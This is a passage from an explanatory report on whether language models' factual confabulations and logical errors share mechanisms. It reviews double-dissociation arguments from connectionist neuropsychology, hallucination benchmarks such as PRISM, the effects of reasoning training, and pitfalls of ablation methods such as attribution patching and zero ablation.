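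Failing to find double dissociations in a large network is weak evidence that it has no modules. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units, with 100 for long multiplication, 100 for long division, and 200 for everything else. A large random lesion would almost always damage both the multiplication and the division units, so an experimenter could make a great many such lesions without discovering that the two groups are separate.

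Large networks can also produce a double dissociation without any influential units. Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, designed one that draws loops and spirals by repeatedly applying the equation

x(n+1) = λ · x(n) · (1 − x(n−1))

Plotting each value against the one before gives a spiral when λ is below 2 and a loop when it is above 2. Ganis and Chater spread the calculation over groups of units so that no single unit mattered much. Suppose the network uses λ = 1.95 for spirals and 2.05 for loops. Damage that removes mainly excitatory connections might multiply λ by 0.95, which turns 2.05 into about 1.95, so the network can draw only spirals. Damage to mainly inhibitory connections can raise λ, leaving the network able to draw only loops.

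But this network would not produce a reversed association, the pattern Dunn and Kirsner test for. As the multiplier rises, loop drawing never gets worse and spiral drawing never gets better, so all the conditions lie on one falling curve. Ganis and Chater suggest checking whether people can do the two tasks at once. If they can, they probably don't rely on a system of this kind for those tasks, because the network can't draw a loop and a spiral at the same time.

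### Concrete and abstract words

In 1995 David Plaut published a simulation based on a double dissociation between two patients with reading impairments. CAV read 55 percent of abstract words correctly and 36 percent of concrete ones, while PW read 13 percent of abstract words and 67 percent of concrete ones. This crossover could suggest that the brain handles the two kinds of word separately.

Plaut used a network, developed with Shallice, that learned to go from the letters of 40 words to their meanings and then to their sounds. It represented each meaning by switching on some of 98 units that stood for features, more for concrete words than for abstract ones. Connections from the letters, through a layer of ten hidden units, produced a first approximation of the meaning. Ten "clean-up" units then exchanged signals with the meaning units to turn this approximation into the exact meaning.

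Removing 20 percent of the connections from the letters to the hidden units severely impaired the reading of abstract words and relatively spared concrete ones. Removing 70 percent of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. Concrete words have richer meanings, so the clean-up units can recover them from a poor first approximation, but they also depend more on those units. Abstract words have fewer features and rely more on an accurate first approximation. Every connection took part in processing both kinds of word, so the network is a working example of the M1 and M2 structure.

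Plaut called the result "double dissociation without modularity". Bullinaria, who had argued that fully distributed networks don't produce valid double dissociations of this kind, replies that the disagreement is only about the word "module". Plaut damaged two different places, which contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees. Whether these places count as modules depends on the definition. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defines a module as innate, hard-wired and closed to information from elsewhere, while the neuropsychologist Max Coltheart requires none of these properties. Bullinaria suggests avoiding the word.

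*Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* describes the traditional picture of the mind as a set of discrete components, each with its own function or type of representation. On that picture, the patients CAV and PW would be evidence for one component that handles abstract words and another that handles concrete words. Plaut's network has two components that do different things, but neither is reserved for one kind of word. Similarly, if ablating an early layer of a language model mainly damaged factual recall and ablating a later one mainly damaged reasoning, the two layers might perform successive steps that both tasks need.

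### Frequency can look like regularity

In Virginia Marchman's 1993 simulation of past tenses, regular verbs became increasingly vulnerable to damage, while irregular ones were hard to destroy. This seemed to contradict the finding that networks lose exceptions first, but Bullinaria points out that the network was trained on irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones. Frequent training protects an item against damage much as regularity does, and here the effect of frequency was stronger.

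Bullinaria then trained networks with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, varying how much more often the irregular ones appeared. When they appeared about 30 times as often, light damage destroyed mostly regular items and heavy damage mostly irregular ones. The two effects changed at different rates depending on whether the damage removed hidden units or connections. Bullinaria obtained a crossover in a single, fully distributed network by choosing the right amount of each type of damage.

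This required careful balancing, and Bullinaria asks whether such a balance is too unnatural to matter. It may not be, because languages tend to lose or regularize irregular words that people don't use often. The irregular verbs that survive are therefore mostly common ones, so the balance can arise naturally.

The same confound can affect comparisons between facts and logic. Valid syllogisms follow general rules, while each birthday is effectively an exception that a model has to memorise. If language models resemble Bullinaria's networks in this respect, diffuse damage should destroy obscure birthdays before simple syllogisms, even if one mechanism handles both. Using Einstein's birthday and an unusual form of syllogism might reverse the result. An experimenter would need to vary an item's frequency in the training data independently of whether it follows a rule.

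### Inference to the best explanation

Davies accepts that double dissociations can arise without separate modules, but denies that this undermines neuropsychology. When Juola and Plunkett (1998) called a paper *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, they seemed to be correcting a belief that double dissociations prove something. Davies notes that nobody writes papers called "Reaction times don't mean much", because nobody expects reaction times to prove a theory. In Davies's view, neuropsychologists have always used *inference to the best explanation* rather than a special rule for inferring separate modules from a double dissociation. They list the plausible explanations of the evidence and choose the one that is most probable or explains the most.

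Early theories of the mind were mostly diagrams of boxes and arrows. A diagram with a separate box for each task could explain a double dissociation, at least in outline, while one in which both tasks used all the same boxes could not. Researchers therefore often had only one plausible explanation. Davies values the network simulations because they provide more plausible explanations, which researchers then have to compare properly.

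Such a comparison depends on how probable each theory makes the evidence. In a 2006 study that Davies discusses, Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow trained one network to produce plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1 percent of its connections. They counted a copy as dissociated if it kept at least 95 percent of its original performance on one kind of word and no more than 50 percent on another. By this standard, 126 copies lost irregular verbs and kept regular ones, and one copy did the reverse. Two copies picked at random would therefore form a double dissociation about 1.3 times in a million.

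Let T1 be the theory that one route handles both tasks, T2 the theory that there are two routes, and DD the observation of a double dissociation. Bayes' theorem gives

P(T2 | DD) / P(T1 | DD) = [P(DD | T2) / P(DD | T1)] × [P(T2) / P(T1)]

The first bracketed ratio, the likelihood ratio, measures how far the evidence shifts the odds towards two routes. The second is the odds before considering the evidence.

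Davies illustrates this with an imaginary brain that has only two locations. If there is one route, the probability that two patients show a double dissociation is 0.001. If there are two routes, there is an even chance that both are spread through the whole brain, in which case the probability is still 0.001, or that each has its own location. With separate locations, the probability is 0.1 if the patients' injuries are in different places and 0 if they are in the same place. If these two possibilities are equally likely, the overall probability given two routes is

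½ × 0.001 + ½ × (½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0) = 0.0255

which is 25.5 times the probability given one route. If scans show that the injuries are in different places, the ratio rises to 50.5. These figures are invented, but they show how evidence can be strong without being conclusive. If other evidence had made one route 100 times as probable as two, a ratio of 25.5 would still leave it about four times as probable.

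The higher figure holds only if each route is in the same place in both patients. If the two routes are as likely as not to be swapped in one patient, knowing where the injuries are adds no evidence, and the ratio falls back to 25.5. Ablation studies avoid this problem when they compare two ablations of the same model.

### Does the reply meet Chater's objection?

Despite their disagreement, neither Davies nor Chater gives double dissociations a special status. Both think that data from patients can constrain theories, and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits. Even a single dissociation can be strong evidence against a whole class of theories if none of them can reproduce it. For example, one patient, WB, could read 90 percent of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones, which is hard to explain with some network models of reading.

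Davies's reply rebuts the claim that a double dissociation is worthless as evidence. It is less successful in the case of the prawns and peanuts, where the question is how much two routes overlap rather than whether there are one or two. Accidental injuries do provide some evidence about overlap, because a double dissociation is more likely if the two tasks are largely separate than if they differ only in two tiny components. An injury will rarely hit one tiny component and miss everything else.

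Ablation removes much of this difference. An experimenter who tests every small component of a language model will probably find the two tiny ones if they exist. We should then expect a double dissociation whether the tasks share almost everything or almost nothing, so the likelihood ratio between these two theories is close to 1. Searching causes a similar problem even in a network with a single route. The figure of 1.3 in a million applies to two damaged copies chosen at random, but someone who examined all 13,720 copies and reported only the most striking pair would have found a double dissociation.

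Reporting what all the ablations did would be more informative. Most small ablations that do any harm should impair both factual recall and reasoning if the two share nearly all their components, but only one if they are largely separate. The balance between the two single dissociations also matters. Plunkett and Bandelow argue that a single route would produce a ratio as lopsided as 126 to 1, and that damage to two routes should give more even numbers. Large ablations tend to impair everything, so comparisons of these counts need to hold ablation size constant.

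For someone trying to repair a model, where the errors arise may matter more than how much machinery factual recall and reasoning share. If one small component produces most factual confabulations and another produces most logical errors, correcting the first will leave the logical errors in place, even if the model uses all its other components for both tasks.

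## Telling false facts from faulty inferences

The arguments about double dissociation assume two tasks, one on which only factual recall can fail and one on which only inference can. Few tests of language models come close to separating the two. Wu, Wang and colleagues point out in *PRISM* (2026) that popular hallucination benchmarks mix different kinds of questions, so a wrong answer could mean that the model lacked the fact, reasoned badly or ignored the instructions. If an ablation lowered scores on both such a benchmark and a logic test, this might be only because some of the benchmark's questions also require logic.

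### Four ways to go wrong

A model asked "Was Marie Curie older than Lise Meitner?" can fail in several ways. Curie was born in 1867 and Meitner in 1878, so the answer is yes. The model might retrieve a false date for Meitner, say 1858, and correctly infer from it that Meitner was older. It might have both dates right and draw the wrong conclusion from them. It might have no date for Meitner and answer when it should have abstained. Or it might make one of these mistakes in its working and fail to catch it when checking the result. The final answer doesn't reveal every error, since a model that dates Meitner's birth to 1880 can still correctly answer yes.

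Factual confabulation and logical error might share the components that let errors through without sharing the ones that produce them. Deciding whether to answer and checking the result apply to facts and conclusions alike, though people who ask whether the two errors share a mechanism usually have retrieval and inference in mind. If an ablation stopped a model from checking its work, invented dates and invalid conclusions would both become more common, even if recall and inference used entirely different components. Intervening on neurons linked to answering when unsure could also affect both kinds of error.

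Losing an ability is also different from producing an error. Suppose that a model answers 100 birthday questions, and that an experimenter then changes the model in one of three ways:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Forgets facts and declines more often | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Forgets facts and guesses | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Keeps its facts but rarely declines | 55 | 42 | 3 |

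Accuracy falls by 20 points in both models that forget, but only the one that guesses gives more wrong birthdays. In the model that rarely declines to answer, a few lucky guesses raise accuracy, while false statements more than double. A study of factual confabulation therefore has to count wrong answers and refusals separately.

Logic tests also need a separate option for "I can't work out the answer", because "nothing follows" is the correct answer to the sparrow syllogism, not a refusal.

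### Sorting questions and sorting answers

Wu and colleagues designed PRISM to provide cleaner tests. It has 9,448 questions in 65 tasks, which they divide by four types of error. Knowledge errors come from false or outdated stored information, and missing-knowledge errors come from information the model never acquired. In a reasoning error, the model has the facts but fails to combine them, and in an instruction error, it breaks a rule such as a word limit.

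Language models did the first sorting. One of them read each question with its reference answer and assigned one of the four labels. Two panels of 40 human experts then kept, revised or rejected the candidates, and 28 percent of the original 33,334 remained.

The labels therefore describe the questions, not the wrong answers that models gave. A model that misremembers a formula in a maths problem is counted as making a reasoning error. The expert panel for reasoning questions assumed that the model already knows the background each question requires, but an experimenter would want to check that assumption. The reasoning category is also much broader than logic. Of its 2,995 questions, 1,117 involve summarising, simplifying or extracting information from a dialogue, and only 636 come under logical fallacies.

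Scoring is also a problem, because Wu and colleagues define the hallucination rate as 100 minus the score. On a question with a fixed answer, "I don't know" therefore counts the same as a false date. The missing-knowledge questions probably work differently, since more than half of them (1,221 of 2,078) concern private matters, invented entities or recent news, where declining may often be the right response. A low error rate on these questions might reflect abstaining when appropriate more than recalling facts correctly.

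Wu and colleagues tested 24 models. These are some of the error rates, in percent:

| Model | Knowledge error | Missing knowledge | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.8 | 6.4 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.3 | 12.8 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8 | 5.6 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.3 | 9.0 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.3 | 8.7 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5 | 14.0 | 54.5 |

The newest of these models date from late 2025 and have successors by now, so the pattern of errors matters more than the exact rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro made more knowledge errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash but far fewer reasoning errors, so models evidently don't line up on a single scale from worse to better. But Pro and Flash have different weights, so comparing them is like comparing two patients who already differed before their injuries. The result doesn't identify separate mechanisms inside either model.

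Across all 24 models, Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between the rankings on knowledge errors and reasoning errors, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This correlation may not reflect a shared mechanism, because better models tend to be better at most things. Knowledge errors also correlated less with missing knowledge (0.46) than with reasoning errors. If these correlations measured shared mechanisms, knowledge errors would have more in common with reasoning errors than with missing knowledge, which seems unlikely.

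Zeng and colleagues, who built the HalluGuard detector, classified wrong answers instead of questions. They attributed 88.9 percent of 3,499 errors on Natural, a large collection of written instructions for varied tasks, to reasoning and the rest to false facts. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, they attributed 98.1 percent of 1,985 errors to reasoning. Where they give these figures, they don't explain who or what classified the errors. The MATH-500 counts (1,946 reasoning errors and 19 factual ones) fall 20 short of the total, perhaps because 19 is a misprint for 39.

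Even if the classification is accurate, such percentages depend mostly on the questions in the test. Maths problems contain few facts for a model to get wrong, while questions about people's birthdays would produce mostly factual errors.

Zeng and colleagues also claim a "double dissociation". Their HalluGuard method adds a score meant to track gaps in what a model learned to a score meant to track instability as the model writes. The knowledge score had a correlation of 0.84 on SQuAD, a reading test, and 0.42 on MATH-500, while the instability score had correlations of 0.39 and 0.88. But they did not damage any part of a model, so the pattern shows only that the two scores suit different tests. SQuAD also gives the model a passage containing the answer, so errors on it need not involve stored knowledge.

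### A false premise and valid arithmetic

One of Zeng and colleagues' own examples shows how hard the sorting can be. John saves $3 a day for four weeks and then buys a $12 toy. How much does he have left? Four weeks are 28 days, but the model turned "4 weeks" into "40 days" and carried on from there:

correct: 3 × 28 − 12 = 72

model: 3 × 40 − 12 = 108

The two calculations have the same steps, and both are valid. The only false statement is that four weeks last 40 days. The question doesn't give the length of a week, so the model had to supply that fact. By this report's definitions, the model made a factual confabulation, drew a valid inference from it and then failed to check the result.

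In HalluGuard, by contrast, the knowledge score rises slightly at the "40 days" step, but the reasoning-driven share grows as the model carries the false number forward, and it dominates by the time the model reaches $108. PRISM would also count a wrong answer here as a reasoning error, because the question is a maths problem. Both methods attribute the error to reasoning even though the inference was sound.

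Even the label "factual confabulation" could be wrong, because the model may have stored the length of a week correctly and slipped in writing out the number. An experimenter can check by changing the question. "How many days are there in four weeks?" tests recall alone, and replacing "four weeks" with "28 days" in the original question tests the arithmetic alone. A model that passes both tests but still fails the original has the fact and can do the arithmetic, but doesn't apply the fact to the problem.

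Another option is to plant the false premise. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of research on reasoning models, recommends giving models supported, unsupported and refuted premises and measuring how often the models reuse them. This is better than observing that solutions containing false facts are less accurate, since difficult questions could cause both the false facts and the wrong answers. A model told to assume that four weeks last 40 days should answer $108, and answering $72 would be the logical error.

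### The case for a single origin

If a model answered $72 in that case, what it had learned would have overridden what it was told. In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) include this kind of override in a unified account of both errors. They represent knowledge as a network of people linked by relations such as "friend of", and reasoning as finding a path through it. In one version of the task, the prompt lists some of the links and the model may use only those. In the other, the prompt gives only a start and an end, and the model has to find a path from memory.

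When the prompt lists links, models may use one that exists in the network but isn't on the list. For example, if the prompt says that John leads to Kim and Kim to Scott, a model may go straight from John to Scott because it learned that link in training. Dai and colleagues call this *path reuse*, and it resembles accepting the invalid syllogism about sparrows. When models work from memory, they may instead shorten a path from David through John to Kim into a direct link from David to Kim that doesn't exist. This error, *path compression*, is closer to factual confabulation.

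Dai and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to see when each error appears. On a network of 10 points with nearly 4 million possible examples, the model first learned which links exist and only later learned to follow the list in the prompt. When it trained on 0.1 percent of the examples, further training didn't eliminate path reuse. On networks of 1,000 points, models working from memory reached near-perfect accuracy and then got worse. In a network with 50 communities (clusters of closely linked points), accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.85, and the most common error was jumping to a point three links away.

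Their explanation for path compression is that a model learns which points tend to follow a given point at all, as well as which one comes next. Its prediction then blends the two:

q(u | v) = w₁P₁(u | v) + w₂P₂(u | v) + …

Here P₁(u | v) is the chance that u comes directly after v in a training path, P₂(u | v) is the chance that it comes two steps later, and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose David has three friends who are equally likely to come next, and all of them lead to Kim. With w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.4, each friend gets a probability of 0.2 and Kim gets 0.4, so the model skips the friends and picks Kim.

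This account traces both errors to one training objective, predicting the next token. That supports a common cause in training, but not a shared component. Dai and colleagues did no ablations, and their two errors arise in nearly opposite conditions. Path reuse appears when a model has trained too little or on too few examples, and path compression appears when it has trained too long. One faulty component would not obviously produce that timing. Still, both problems can occur in one model. The model trained on 0.1 percent of the examples kept ignoring the prompt's list and, late in training, also began to use more links that don't exist.

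Path compression is not purely a failure of recall, either. Finding a path from memory takes several steps, and a model that skips John might still answer correctly if asked whether David knows John.

Wu and colleagues describe a similar conflict in existing language models. When the evidence in a prompt contradicted what a model had learned, the model spread its attention over general terms instead of the decisive words and answered from memory. When the model lacked the relevant knowledge and the prompt was misleading, it focused on the misleading words. Their evidence is attention maps, which show where attention heads gather information but not whether that information determines the answer. They also classify an answer from memory that contradicts the prompt as a knowledge error, while Dai and colleagues classify the same behaviour as a failure to reason from the context. Such differences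 in classification partly determine whether the two errors seem to share an origin.

### Training a model to reason

Experimenters can also train a model to reason better, instead of ablating parts of it, and then test its recall. If a single fault caused both kinds of error, a model that reasons better should also invent fewer facts.

Wu and colleagues tried this on a small scale with Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the base model with a version tuned to follow instructions and a version trained on worked solutions to school maths problems. The error rates, in percent, were:

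| Version | Knowledge | Missing knowledge | Instructions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 43.2 | 12.0 | 35.3 | 95.0 |
| Instruction-tuned | 38.6 | 11.8 | 33.8 | 95.2 |
| Trained on maths solutions | 67.0 | 29.6 | 61.9 | 89.1 |

Training on maths solutions cut maths errors by 6 points but raised knowledge errors by 24 points and instruction errors by 27. These results may not show a dissociation, because the training may simply have made the model worse at everything other than maths problems. Even after training, the model got 89 percent of the maths problems wrong.

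The two tuned versions form a crossover, in which one makes fewer maths errors and the other makes fewer knowledge errors. But all three versions lie on one falling curve when maths errors are plotted against knowledge errors, so a single variable, such as how far training had pushed the model towards writing maths solutions, could explain all three results.

Comparisons of larger models have found effects in both directions. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compares reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, two sets of short factual questions. The four reasoning models trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, were more accurate than their counterparts on both tests. Models trained with only one of these methods tended to be less accurate, with exceptions such as a 70-billion-parameter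 Llama model trained only by imitation, which rose from 74.1 to 75.2 percent on TriviaQA.

By contrast, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that models hallucinated much more on all three benchmarks after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long worked solutions. The researchers sorted 200 errors from one benchmark by hand and traced most of them to incorrect reasoning steps. Some of the extra hallucinations may therefore have been logical errors made on the way to a factual answer.

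The studies might disagree partly because they measured different things. The one with the more favourable results measured accuracy, while the other counted untruthful answers and false judgements. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* cites two studies in which reinforcement learning made models less willing to abstain, even on unanswerable questions. In the birthday example, the model that rarely declines is more accurate than the original but makes more than twice as many false statements. Both the favourable and unfavourable findings could be correct for a model like that, but they came from different tests and partly different models, so this explanation is only a possibility.

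If reduced abstention is the explanation, reasoning training mainly affects whether a model answers, and a different reward should reverse the effect. Some evidence suggests that it does. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes TruthRL, a method that rewards correct answers, hallucinations and expressions of uncertainty differently and significantly reduces hallucination. *KnowRL* (2025) splits a model's written reasoning into single factual claims, checks them against a knowledge base and rewards those it supports. So it matters what reinforcement learning rewards, and there may be no general answer to whether it raises hallucination.

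Recent models show no sign that reasoning has to come at the expense of factual accuracy. The 13 models that PRISM lists as thinking before they answer averaged 18.6 percent knowledge errors and 25.0 percent reasoning errors. The other 11 averaged 21.1 and 35.9 percent. The comparison is weak because the second group includes two small, older Llama models with reasoning error rates of 54 percent. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* raises the same objection to comparisons of paired models, because the data, rewards and optimisation all change together and the effect of reasoning can't be isolated.

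The review also cites a cleaner comparison within a single model, in which more computation before answering improved recall. Written reasoning evidently helps a model retrieve facts, so a reasoning model's score on a factual test may depend partly on how it reasons, unless the experimenter makes it answer immediately.

### From training effects to components

Suppose a better-controlled study found that reasoning training halved a model's errors on syllogisms but doubled the number of invented birthdays, without changing how often the model declined to answer or how well it followed instructions. This would be good evidence that fixing one kind of error doesn't necessarily fix the other.

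If training made reasoning errors rarer but factual errors more common, that would not show that the two kinds of error come from separate components. Training can change weights throughout a network, and it might reassign neurons from recalling facts to reasoning. Factual recall would then get worse because the two abilities share those neurons. If both kinds of error became rarer instead, training might have improved two separate components, or it might only have made the model better at checking its answers.

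Research on which parts of a model reasoning training changes doesn't remove this ambiguity. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* cites work in which the gains from reinforcement learning were spread across the whole network. It also cites an analysis in which imitation training produced new attention heads that contribute to reasoning, while reinforcement learning activated far fewer. An experimenter could test whether training has reassigned a component by ablating it before and after training and comparing how much recall and reasoning decline each time.

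## How ablations are made and how they mislead

To compare factual recall with reasoning, an experimenter collects a set of questions for each and scores every component of the model by how much each task seems to depend on it. The experimenter then replaces the activations (the numbers a component outputs) of the highest-scoring components while the model runs, and measures accuracy on both tasks. Because any damage might lower accuracy, the experimenter also does this to an equal number of randomly chosen components in the same layers for comparison. A mistake at any of these steps can create a false dissociation or hide a real one.

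Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ablated neurons in six models on 46 tasks. They wrote each question in two nearly identical versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, they chose the 0.1 percent of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores. They then tested the model on each of the other 45 tasks while replacing those neurons' activations with the ones from the other version of the question. Such pairs are easy to write for recall and logic. "Marie Curie was born in" can be paired with "Lise Meitner was born in", and changing one "all" to "some" can make a valid syllogism invalid.

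### Estimating which components matter

The direct way to score a neuron is *activation patching*: replace its activation with the one from the other version of the question, run the model again and see how much the answer changes. This takes a separate run for every neuron. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. *Attribution patching* estimates all these effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which is the calculation that finds gradients during training:

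estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂L/∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation on the original question and a′ is its activation on the other version. L is the logit difference, the model's raw score (logit) for the right answer minus its raw score for the wrong one. The gradient ∂L/∂a is the rate at which L changes when a changes slightly.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on the Curie question and 0.5 on the Meitner question, and the gradient is 0.4. The estimated effect is

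(0.5 − 2.0) × 0.4 = −0.6

so the swap should reduce the model's preference for 1867 over 1878 by 0.6. But this treats L as a straight line, and the gradient may change between 2.0 and 0.5. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that the largest error is usually half the curvature times the square of the change in activation. With a curvature of −0.4, that adds ½ × (−0.4) × 1.5² = −0.45. The true effect is then about −1.05, nearly twice the estimate.

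These errors can remove an important component from the list. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Zhang and Wang found an attention head that ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Kramár and colleagues describe two common causes. A head may already give almost all its attention to one word, so a slight change has no effect even though a full replacement would redirect its attention. Or a component may help the answer by one route and hurt it by another, so a small error in either estimate can make the total look close to zero.

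The error can also differ between tasks, which matters more for a dissociation. Zhang and Wang compared estimated and true effects for the five heads that mattered most. The average error was 42 to 69 percent of the range of true effects on factual recall, depending on the model, but only 15 to 22 percent on completing sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The tasks also used different replacements (a random word for facts, swapped names for the sentences), so the gap may not be due to recall itself. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their correction for curvature reduced the error from 20 to 4 percent on sentence completion, but only from 53 to 49 percent on factual recall.

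If attribution patching scores are much less accurate for recall than for reasoning, the list of "recall neurons" will contain more mistakes. It could then share few neurons with the list of "reasoning neurons" even if both tasks depend on the same ones. Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching only to rank candidates, then testing the top ones by activation patching.

### What to put in place of an activation

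Suppose a neuron helps a model judge whether statements are true. Its activation is 12 on a true statement and 8 on a matching false one. An experimenter could replace it in several ways:

| Method | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The neuron's average over many prompts, here about 10 |
| Resample ablation | Its activation on another prompt, picked at random |
| Optimal ablation | Whichever constant does the least harm to the task |

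Setting this neuron's activation to zero can mislead because the activation never normally comes near zero. Later layers learned to respond to values between 8 and 12, where a lower value means "false", so they may treat 0 as an extreme case of "false" whether or not the statement is true. The model might then call every statement false, and its accuracy would fall to 50 percent on a test with equal numbers of true and false statements. This would look like a complete loss of knowledge, although the ablation had mainly biased the model toward answering "false".

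Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put a number on this. They place every replacement value v on a scale:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two matching statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. Setting λ = 1 leaves the model unaltered, λ = 0 gives the neuron a neutral value, and λ = −1 gives it the activation from the opposite statement. For the true statement above, m is 10 and Δ is −4, so setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −5, far beyond swapping in the activation from the false statement. For the false statement, setting the neuron to zero gives λ = +5, which strengthens its original signal. Both values of λ are determined by the neuron's usual activations, not chosen by the experimenter, and they will differ from one pair of statements to the next.

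Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish *deletion*, the loss of information about the input, from *spoofing*, the insertion of false or inconsistent information. Replacing a component's output with any constant deletes everything the component could convey about the particular input, so if one constant does more harm than another, the extra harm must come from spoofing. Li and Janson find the least harmful constant by starting from the average output and adjusting it step by step. For the median component on the task with Mary and John, this constant did 33 percent as much harm as mean ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and only 11 percent as much as zero ablation, so most of the harm from zero ablation was spoofing.

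Zeroing a component that is irrelevant to a task can still disrupt components that matter for it. All components read from the same residual stream, so the zero can give later ones an input unlike any in training, as *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains. If accuracy falls after a zero ablation, the experimenter can't tell whether the task depended on the ablated component or the zero disrupted others. For this reason, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, prefer to replace the activation with one from a matched prompt.

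The gentler methods also cause problems when comparing two tasks. Mean ablation with an average over birthday questions would preserve whatever those questions have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a date. An average over all kinds of text would remove most of that information. Optimal ablation finds a constant for one task, and the best constant for birthdays may not be the best for syllogisms. Using a different constant for each task means comparing two different ablations. It is sensible to repeat the study with more than one method, as Han and colleagues did. They found similar results with swapped activations, averages and zeros.

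### Random components and fresh questions

If ablating 300 chosen neurons lowers recall by 20 points and ablating 300 random neurons lowers it by 18, the choice hardly mattered. The random neurons should come from the same layers, because some layers are more sensitive to damage. The comparison may still be unfair because the chosen neurons are probably more active than average, so replacing them disturbs the residual stream more.

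*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) deals with this in a vision model by comparing the ablation with random disturbances of the same size and in the same position, but unrelated to what the ablated part had computed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched 5,000 random sets of three attention heads in GPT-2 and kept the 16 that best matched their chosen heads in depth, size of effect on the model's output and harm to performance. This control is demanding, and it seems the right one for a dissociation. Ablating random neurons that lower recall by the same 20 points would show whether reasoning normally survives that much damage to recall.

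Gong and colleagues matched these sets on one group of prompts and tested them on another. Without that separation, chance can look like an effect. Suppose none of a model's 10,000 neurons matters for birthday questions, but ablating any one of them randomly changes a few borderline answers. If the resulting changes in accuracy have a standard deviation of 2 points, the largest fall among the 10,000 will be about 8 points. If the experimenter looks for the neuron whose ablation lowers accuracy on birthdays most relative to syllogisms, the largest gap will be about 11 points. On new questions, the expected effect of ablating either neuron is zero.

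Ahmad and colleagues were stricter. They used the model's weights to list their candidates before running any ablation, and never revised the list. They also fitted their predictions at three values of λ and tested them at other values.

Testing on fresh questions removes the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct for having searched for a selective neuron. A thorough search will probably find one that affects only answers about birthdays, no matter how many mechanisms the two tasks share.

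### When the kind of damage changes the result

Researchers who damaged artificial neural networks in the 1990s mostly found that cutting connections, removing units and adding noise all seemed to produce the same deficits. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, tested this with a network that stores knowledge about animals and artefacts such as tools and vehicles.

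Lambon Ralph and colleagues used a network of this design in 2007 to explain a difference between two groups of patients. People with semantic dementia lose knowledge of all kinds of objects, while people with brain damage from the herpes simplex virus often have more trouble with living things. Cutting the network's connections reproduced the pattern in semantic dementia, and adding noise to the connections reproduced the pattern in the herpes patients. The two patterns could therefore come from different kinds of damage to one system.

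Guest and colleagues trained 20 networks on each of two sets of 48 items, both with the properties that supposedly produced the original result. They then damaged each network at many levels of severity and plotted how often it named animals and artefacts correctly. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the area between the two curves. Positive numbers mean that damage impaired the naming of animals more than artefacts, and negative numbers mean the reverse.

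| Damage | First training set | Second training set |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections | −0.001 to 0.007 | −0.022 to −0.016 |
| Adding noise to connections | 0.068 to 0.079 | 0.014 to 0.026 |
| Removing units | 0.001 to 0.014 | −0.019 to −0.006 |
| Weakening all connections | 0.007 to 0.014 | −0.017 to −0.011 |

The first training set reproduced the 2007 result. With the second, cutting connections hurt artefacts more. Other researchers have seen this pattern in some stroke patients, but the theory did not predict it. The effects of removing units and weakening connections also changed direction. When Guest and colleagues generated 20 versions of the second set, the effects of cutting and noise were reliable, but those of removing units and weakening connections were not.

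Networks trained on the second set therefore show a double dissociation even though the two kinds of damage did not differ in location, since both the cuts and the noise fell at random across the whole network. If the two kinds of damage left the same average accuracy, the result would also be a crossover. The gaps are small, but they show that a crossover can depend on how the experimenter damages the network.

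Guest and colleagues trace the differences to the items. Animals had more features than artefacts in both sets (about 42 for a bird and 25 for a tool in the first set), and the features occurred together in different patterns. In a second network, which carried out routine sequences of actions, such differences between items played no direct part, and four of the five kinds of damage had equivalent effects. Birthdays and syllogisms differ far more than birds and hammers do, so we should expect the method of ablation to matter when comparing a model's performance on them.

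### Self-repair

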